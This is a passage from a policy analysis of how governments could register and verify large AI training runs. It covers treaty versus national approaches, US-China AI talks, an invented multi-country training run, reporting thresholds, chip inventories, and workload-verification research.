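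- Negotiations on limits, and trials of the checks, come only in the third stage.
- The agreement itself takes effect in the fourth.

Neither country could make the second-stage declarations without some national system for collecting the facts, so in practice the two camps differ over which partners to start with. Belfield starts with allies and expects China to stay outside for a long time. Scher and colleagues start with China, because an agreement without it would not serve their purpose. National records collected mainly to deny chips to Chinese companies could well delay Scher and colleagues' approach, but neutral records of every large run, whoever is behind it, are unlikely to do so.

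The opposite objection is that a treaty will come too late. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today will take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. Sixteen H100s could finish a training run of that size in nine days, and it would fall below even the draft's reporting threshold. This is why the draft also restricts research on better algorithms and chips, the part of the plan its drafters say they like least. If negotiations took a decade, the thresholds in the text would be useless by the time governments ratified it.

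Treaty supporters reply that political will can appear suddenly, after an accident or a frightening demonstration, and that governments will then need a finished text. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty text for that situation, and they think officials could locate the largest data centers within days or weeks. Supporters also argue that starting with national rules is slow. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA did not agree its model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding.

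The second reply is fair, but it compares the institutions as if they were finished. A partial national registry provides some information in its first year, while a treaty under negotiation provides none. A government that already had a chip inventory could also meet the draft's 120-day deadline, which Malaysia, for example, could not do today. The lateness charge is a reason to start collecting data now under either plan. It is much weaker support for the claim that national files will grow into an international regime by themselves.

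### Where governments stand

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A former US official who negotiated security agreements with companies over foreign investments reviewed the one-page text in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire). The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The text uses the firmer "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

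The accord is useful for a registry because of the companies it includes. Nvidia sells most of the chips and the other five train large models, so regular meetings could produce a common way to count and report training runs. But the accord doesn't require any of the companies to report a run, and a company could stop cooperating without breaking a law. It is weaker than either path requires, since the domestic-first path begins with a legal duty.

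UN member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Belfield expected the UN to take over some of the writing of scientific reports on AI from the series of summits that Britain began in 2023. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Both include countries with few chips, which alliances of chip producers would leave out. Neither can require reports from states or companies.

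Any treaty would need both the United States and China, and the two governments are holding talks on AI. At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol, in particular to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. When Xi visited Washington in September, the governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They scheduled the next exchange for November.

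*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes both official versions, which are almost identical except that the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government to "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing told reporters it respected the American wording. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House did not specify which incidents would count, what each side would tell the other or when the channel would start.

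Even the modest AI incident channel that the US and China plan depends on national reporting. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. Notifying each other of training runs would require the same two steps, with a threshold based on FLOP instead of the severity of an incident.

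Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

Chip exports, the most important subject for a registry, may also stay off the agenda. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP before the Washington summit that handling exports of advanced American chips in separate meetings could improve the atmosphere. That would make an agreement on incidents easier to reach. But the United States collects its best data on chips abroad through its export controls, so negotiators who left exports out would also lose the records that could be used to check whether a declared training run was plausible.

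## Merging national reports and checking them: a worked example

Negotiators who agreed to merge their national reports would start with files that each country had designed for its own purposes. An invented example shows what those files lack. Larkfield, an American developer, trains one model with 10^26 FLOP and obeys every law. No single provider has enough free H100s, so Larkfield rents them in four countries and does a different stage of the work in each.

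### One run in four host states

| Host state | Stage | FLOP | H100s and time | What the host state's present or planned rules would record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Virginia) | Pre-training | 6 × 10^25 | 40,000 for 50 days | No federal record of the run |
| Malaysia | Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts | 2 × 10^25 | 11,000 for 60 days | Chip imports and some customer data, if the planned law passes |
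| Finland | Generating synthetic training data | 1.5 × 10^25 | 10,000 for 50 days | The site's yearly electricity use |
| Norway | Final adjustments | 5 × 10^24 | 5,500 for 30 days | The registered operator of the site |

The chip figures assume, as before, that an H100 completes about 3 × 10^19 operations a day.

From these records, none of the four governments could tell the others that a run of 10^26 FLOP had taken place. If Larkfield sold the model in the EU, it would have to document the total for the European Commission. The Commission would then hold the only complete figure in any public file, but not the locations. A government that counted only pre-training would put the same run at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 2023 American threshold.

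Suppose all four countries require reports on large runs and send the entries to a common registry. Larkfield reports the whole run to its home government. Whoever controls the chips at each site, whether a cloud provider or a tenant in someone else's building, reports the part done there. The registry therefore receives five entries for this run.

### What the merged file needs

Without a common reference, the registry's staff could add up all five entries and record 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the true amount. They could also mistake the four parts for unrelated jobs, since a developer of this size probably trains several models at once. The simplest remedy is a run identifier, which Larkfield obtains before training begins and gives to every provider. Each entry would carry this number and a label, "whole" or "part", and the parts should add up to the whole.

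The identifier has to stay open for months because Larkfield may decide whether to run the Norwegian stage only after testing the model produced in Malaysia. The registry also needs a rule for compute that contributes to more than one model. If Larkfield used the Finnish data to train two models, the registry could count the 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in full for each, divide it between them or assign it all to the earlier model. Any of these rules would work if every country followed the same one.

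Larkfield might sign the Virginia contract itself, the Finnish one through a local subsidiary, and the Malaysian one through a Singapore company with an unrelated name. Legal Entity Identifiers would tell the companies apart, and a field for the ultimate parent would link the three. The parent field needs a date, because a company's owner can change, as MSFusion's did in Malaysia. Sites also need codes, because without them nobody could compare a run with the chips in the building where it took place.

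Developers measure their work in FLOP and providers bill in chip-hours, so the registry should probably ask each for the figure it already has. The Malaysian provider would report 11,000 H100s for 60 days, or 15.8 million chip-hours. At full speed, those chips could have completed 5.7 × 10^25 operations. Larkfield's declared 2 × 10^25 is 35% of that, which is plausible. A declared 6 × 10^25 would be more than the chips could have done, and 2 × 10^24 would imply that they had been nearly idle or used for other work. The comparison works only if all the countries count operations in the same way.

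Reporting periods also have to match. If Larkfield's pre-training lasted from late November to mid-January, a country that reports quarterly would file two entries for it, while one that reports annually might file nothing until the following spring. The registry could ask each host to break down its part of a run by calendar quarter, with start and end dates, and treat the run's total as provisional until all the hosts have filed.

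Governments would find it harder to agree on confidentiality. Norway needs to know about work on its own territory but has no obvious right to know the name of Larkfield's Malaysian provider. Malaysia would want to know whether BIS could use Malaysian entries to punish Malaysian operators. If it could, operators would have a reason to report as little as possible. The terms would therefore have to specify who may read each field, for what purposes, whether readers may pass it on, and what happens after a leak.

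Governments could reduce the risk by sending the registry less information. Registry staff need only the run identifier, the FLOP, the chip-hours and the dates to add up Larkfield's four parts. The home government could keep the names and disclose them only if the figures failed to match. But staff could not then tell when a company had registered one large project under two identifiers, because they would not know that both belonged to the same company. Even so, a first version of the registry could probably start this way, since it would show how many runs of reportable size had taken place and in which countries, which no government can establish now.

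### How low the reporting floor must be

Each host state will want a minimum size below which nobody has to report. Call this reporting floor f, and suppose that a run extends over n host states. The registry learns of the run if at least one part reaches the floor. The other n − 1 parts may each fall just short of it, so the computation missing from the file can come close to:

**(n − 1) × f**

Suppose the governments want the missing amount to stay below 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% of a 10^26 FLOP run. With ten hosts, up to nine parts could be missing, so f can be at most 10^25 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

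With that floor, the registry is certain to receive a report of at least one part if all the hosts participate and companies report honestly, because the largest of ten parts must contain at least a tenth of the run. That is 10^25 FLOP, or nine times the floor. The table gives the floor for other numbers of hosts.

| Host states | Highest floor that keeps the missing part under 10% of a 10^26 run | H100s that would reach the floor in 66 days |
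|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^25 FLOP | 5,000 |
| 4 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 560 |
| 20 | 5.3 × 10^23 | 260 |

Governments that wanted to register runs of 10^26 FLOP might set their national floor at 10^26 as well. The registry would then miss Larkfield's run entirely, since its largest part is 6 × 10^25 FLOP. With a floor of 10^25, the registry would receive reports of three of the four parts and miss the Norwegian one. With a floor of 1.1 × 10^24, it would receive reports of all four.

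The floor has to apply to all the compute that one run uses within a country. If each provider compared only its own share with the floor, n would be the number of providers instead of the number of countries. With three providers in each of ten countries, n would be 30, and f would have to fall to about 3.4 × 10^23. Countries can avoid this by using the run identifier to add up their providers' figures before applying the floor, but providers must then report even small shares to their own government.

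A low floor would also cover many customers who never come near 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 1.1 × 10^24 takes about 37,000 chip-days, which cost $1.6 million at the $1.80 per H100-hour used earlier. A company that rented 760 H100s, about the limit in the American export rule, would get there in seven weeks, perhaps only by answering its users' questions. The developer knows its planned total, so it could spare these customers by telling its providers which jobs belong to a run of 10^26 FLOP or more. Only those jobs would fall under the low floor. Providers could report all other jobs above a much higher threshold, in case a developer had not disclosed a run.

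A low reporting floor does not commit governments to strict rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI, four of which set thresholds for training. Two would license runs above 10^25 FLOP, and one would ban them. The fourth, the MIRI draft, sets much lower limits. A floor of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP is about a ninth of the threshold in the first three, and its only purpose is to let the registry add up the parts of a run.

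### A chip balance for one site

Larkfield's Malaysian entry depends on the chips that were really there. The registry could check them with the material balance that nuclear inspectors use. Suppose the site opened this year, so its opening stock was zero, and the various files contain these invented figures:

- 20,000 H100s reported as shipped to the site;
- 16,500 installed in servers;
- 2,000 spare, in storage;
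- 500 returned to the manufacturer.

**Unaccounted for = 20,000 − 16,500 − 2,000 − 500 = 1,000 H100s**

The missing chips have a total processing performance of about 15.8 million TPP, more than the 12 million at which the US rule requires a license for restricted customers. They could complete a job at the reporting floor of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 37 days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them nine years. The gap is therefore small for a registry of frontier runs, but BIS would take it seriously because it wants to know whether chips have gone on to China.

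The gap does not prove diversion. If each server holds eight chips, the 1,000 chips are 125 servers, which could be a single shipment that the supplier reported in December and the site received in January. The owner may also have scrapped faulty chips without recording it, or a clerk may have left out one storeroom. Officials would ask for the serial numbers of the 20,000 chips and look for the 1,000 missing from every later list.

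No government holds all four numbers today.

| Figure | Existing or planned file | What the file lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped | US license applications and shipment reports for five countries; Malaysia's planned import declarations | Chips that arrived before the duties began; later moves between buildings |
| Installed | None held by a government; the owner's equipment list | Electricity readings give only a rough check |
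| Spare | None held by a government; the owner's stock records | Stored chips draw no power, so the meter is no help |
| Returned | Malaysia's export permits, since July 2025 | A permit allows a shipment but does not prove that it left |

The two figures that exist only in company files make up 18,500 of the 20,000 chips. A host state could fill this gap on its own by requiring the owner of the chips, who may be a tenant, to file a dated count of installed and spare chips by model. In Norway or Japan, where the November 2026 rule leaves most sales unreported, the registry would also lack the shipment figure.

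The balance and the training-run entry are checked separately, so a site can pass one check and fail the other. In 60 days, 16,500 installed H100s can complete about 3 × 10^25 operations. Larkfield declared 2 × 10^25, so its entry is credible even if the missing 1,000 H100s are never found.

### What outsiders can find without the reports

Even a well-merged file contains only what companies have declared. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the rest of the problem into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips are not used to break the agreement, that newly made chips come under monitoring, and that no large stock of existing chips remains undeclared.

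Seven of the eight proposals include a chip location registry, five include reports on the use of compute, and only two include customer checks. The United States, by contrast, has so far put much of its effort into customer checks.

Investigators can rebuild some of the missing inventory from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates in which Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. That is 5% of the total, the same share as in the invented site's balance.

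Locations are much harder to establish. Epoch has located only 15% of the chips, though it looked just for the largest and most visible sites. An international registry would therefore have ownership data for most chips on its first day but would need the host states to report where the chips were.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as thresholds fall, finding undeclared capacity becomes infeasible before monitoring known chips or tracking new ones does. Officials can monitor known chips individually at any threshold. New chips come from very few factories, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. But officials have to find an undeclared data center from outside, by its size, its power use, or the people and papers connected with it, which are all less conspicuous at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that researchers can still find most sites of about 10,000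 H100s or their equivalent if the owner is not hiding them, but that detection gets much worse below that size.

On the usual assumptions, 10,000 H100s need about eleven months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing an undeclared site that could complete such a run within a year. They have little chance of noticing that part of a run is missing if the part is near the floor of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which the same site could finish in under four days. The registry would have to rely on the reports for small parts.

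Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also leave out legal obstacles and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Their most useful point for a registry is that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for undeclared stocks only once, when the system began. That search gets larger with each year that chips go untracked.

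### How much assurance a declared record gives

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's AI work, assuming a government might spend billions of dollars to break an agreement secretly. They rate a register of AI chips' owners and locations as highly feasible and possible within a year. Inspectors could check the register with the same sample counts and electricity readings that would work in Malaysia.

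Scher and Thiergart expect much less from records of what the chips do. In what they call a low-detail registry, data center operators note whether each job is training or inference (running a finished model), which model and project it belongs to, and how large it is. This is close to the merged file in Larkfield's case. They think an operator could probably falsify such a record, because nobody reruns the work to check it. They describe customer checks as a step toward this kind of registry but doubt that these checks will be applicable to international verification. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that a customer check protects a government from a bad customer, whereas under an agreement between rivals, the provider, the customer and the government may all need checking.

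Alternatively, a developer would keep a much more detailed record, with saved copies of the model from different points in its training and the data and settings needed to repeat each step. A verifier would rerun a few short segments of the training and compare the results. This requires access to the developer's code, so Scher and Thiergart would do it in a data center that both sides trust. They estimate that the method needs one to five years of development.

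They also describe "compute accounting", in which a data center's operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The Malaysian site's 16,500 installed H100s provide about 6 million chip-days a year. An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP would use 3.3 million of them, or 55%, if the chips worked at 35% of their peak. The operator could therefore rule out such a run by proving that more than 45% of the chip time had gone to other work. An auditor who allowed for chips working at 70% of their peak would want proof for 73%.

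To rule out an undeclared part at the reporting floor, the operator would have to account for 99.4% of the year's chip time, or 99.7% on the stricter assumption. Few operators could do that, if only because chips sit idle and customers run confidential jobs. Governments can therefore use the low floor to collect reports from companies willing to comply, but should expect proof only that there was no undeclared work roughly the size of the full run.

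### Disagreement over what is verifiable now

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote that countries could already verify compliance with many AI agreements. The apparent contradiction with Scher and Thiergart arises mostly because the two studies consider different agreements, and Scher is an author of both. Harack and colleagues sort agreements into five families. They consider three of them verifiable today, two with political limits: sharing knowledge, transferring resources such as chips, and pooling resources for a common project. They rate rules about the computations in data centers as unverifiable today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

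A registry has elements of both groups. Governments that exchange reports on training runs are sharing knowledge, which they can do now if each accepts the risk that others will misuse the information. A government that wants proof that another country's reports are true would have to wait, because that proof requires checking computations. Harack and colleagues add that intelligence agencies can check whether declarations are correct and complete, which limits how much a country could leave out without being caught.

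Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed a hard case, in which developers can train across many small sites almost as efficiently as in one large one, better algorithms quickly reduce the computation needed, and agreements may have to cover military and intelligence work. Checking a register of commercial runs would be easier. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that "confidential computing", which lets one party run a program on another's data without seeing the data, is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. The newest Nvidia chips already have this feature. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated the approach with the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic.

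Larkfield could use confidential computing to let an auditor's program read its training logs and return only the total FLOP. Neither the auditor nor the registry would see the logs. But this would confirm only that the total matched the logs, so the auditor would still need some reason to think the logs were complete. Harack would not rely on confidential computing to protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand an attack by a great power.

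*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes equipment for rivals that both sides can inspect. Devices would be attached to every cable that carries information between a data center's cluster and the outside world. Each device would calculate a hash, a short string that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The operator would keep the data. An auditor could later choose a random sample, and the operator would have to supply data matching the recorded hashes to a facility that would check the data without disclosing them. If Larkfield's Malaysian provider had such devices, an auditor could test the declared refinement work months afterwards.

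Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, develops this into a complete system that governments could add to existing data centers. He argues that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or how chips are divided between training and inference, is not enough to prevent covert development between rivals. This objection applies directly to a registry of FLOP. He wants evidence that identifies every job.

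The objection is strong if the agreement limits how developers train or use their models, but weaker if governments only want to know who is training at a large scale. Cankaya also warns that a check can fail because of cheating or an ordinary fault, and that an agreement would collapse if the parties treated every fault as a violation. He wants them to agree in advance on how to investigate. They would need to handle the 1,000 missing chips the same way, since most of the possible explanations are innocent.

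### Workload verification in 2026

Workload verification means checking what chips are doing against what the operator declared. Ansari had pointed out a weakness in power readings, and by autumn 2026 researchers had measured how far finer readings and better analysis could overcome it.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting training with a meter on the power supply of a whole data center. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with this rhythm. The method searches for the rhythm even when its speed drifts. In simulated data where the operator made no attempt to hide the work, it detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run.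 The meter has to take only two readings a second. Other loads with a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms.

A month later, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reported an experiment on a real chip. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He then fitted a model only to the work the operator had declared (answering users and standing idle), so that the model would flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training he had disguised. When he ran the model continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

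The method depends on the verifier's reference recording of the declared work. If that recording is incomplete or corrupt, the monitor may raise constant alarms or, worse, miss training without any sign that it is failing. Kimpson tested the method on a single chip with a model of 168 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and did not test it against an operator that adapted to the detector. The same accuracy may not hold in a hall with thousands of chips and many customers.

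A registry could most immediately use a meter to check nil returns. If a host state reported that a certain site only answered users' questions, meter readings could give some independent support for the claim. They could not confirm the size of Larkfield's run or link any of its parts to Larkfield. In Finland, they might not even show that the work was part of a training run, because generating synthetic data means running a finished model, which probably produces readings much like those from serving customers.

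### Verified disclosures by companies

Auditors could also start with a company's own reports, whatever countries it works in. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), published on November 10 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that developers regularly report how they divide their computing power among uses such as research to improve AI, safety research, and service to outside customers. Independent auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland would like the companies to publish the figures but considers publication less important than the audit.

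Lifland aims to slow the development of more capable AI. Auditors could confirm, for example, that a company used no more than 10% of its compute for AI research. They would have to verify that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal of this kind needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on machines that nobody monitors. He describes his confidence in the argument as medium.

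Larkfield could disclose that 60% of its compute went to AI research, 5% to safety research and 35% to customers. This disclosure would cover all four countries without a run identifier, because the auditors would follow the company's accounts. It would also cover the many small experiments that never reach a reporting floor. Lifland considers these experiments important because a company that delayed its large training runs but kept improving its methods could advance suddenly once the runs resumed.

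The United Nations' brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. Checking allocation would still require judgments that counting FLOP does not. Larkfield's refinement stage in Malaysia, for example, might make the model both safer and more capable, so the company could classify it as either safety or capabilities research. Auditors would need the total as well as the percentages. If they knew only that Larkfield used 60% of its compute for research, they could not tell whether that was 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

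A disclosure system and a registry of host states' reports could therefore each supply information the other lacks. Auditors can see the purpose of a job, which a host state normally cannot, and a host state can require records from operators and tenants who have no contract with the auditors. If auditors visiting the Malaysian site learned that 1,000 H100s were missing, they could ask Larkfield whether it had rented them. Only the owner of the chips and Malaysian customs would have papers showing where the chips went.
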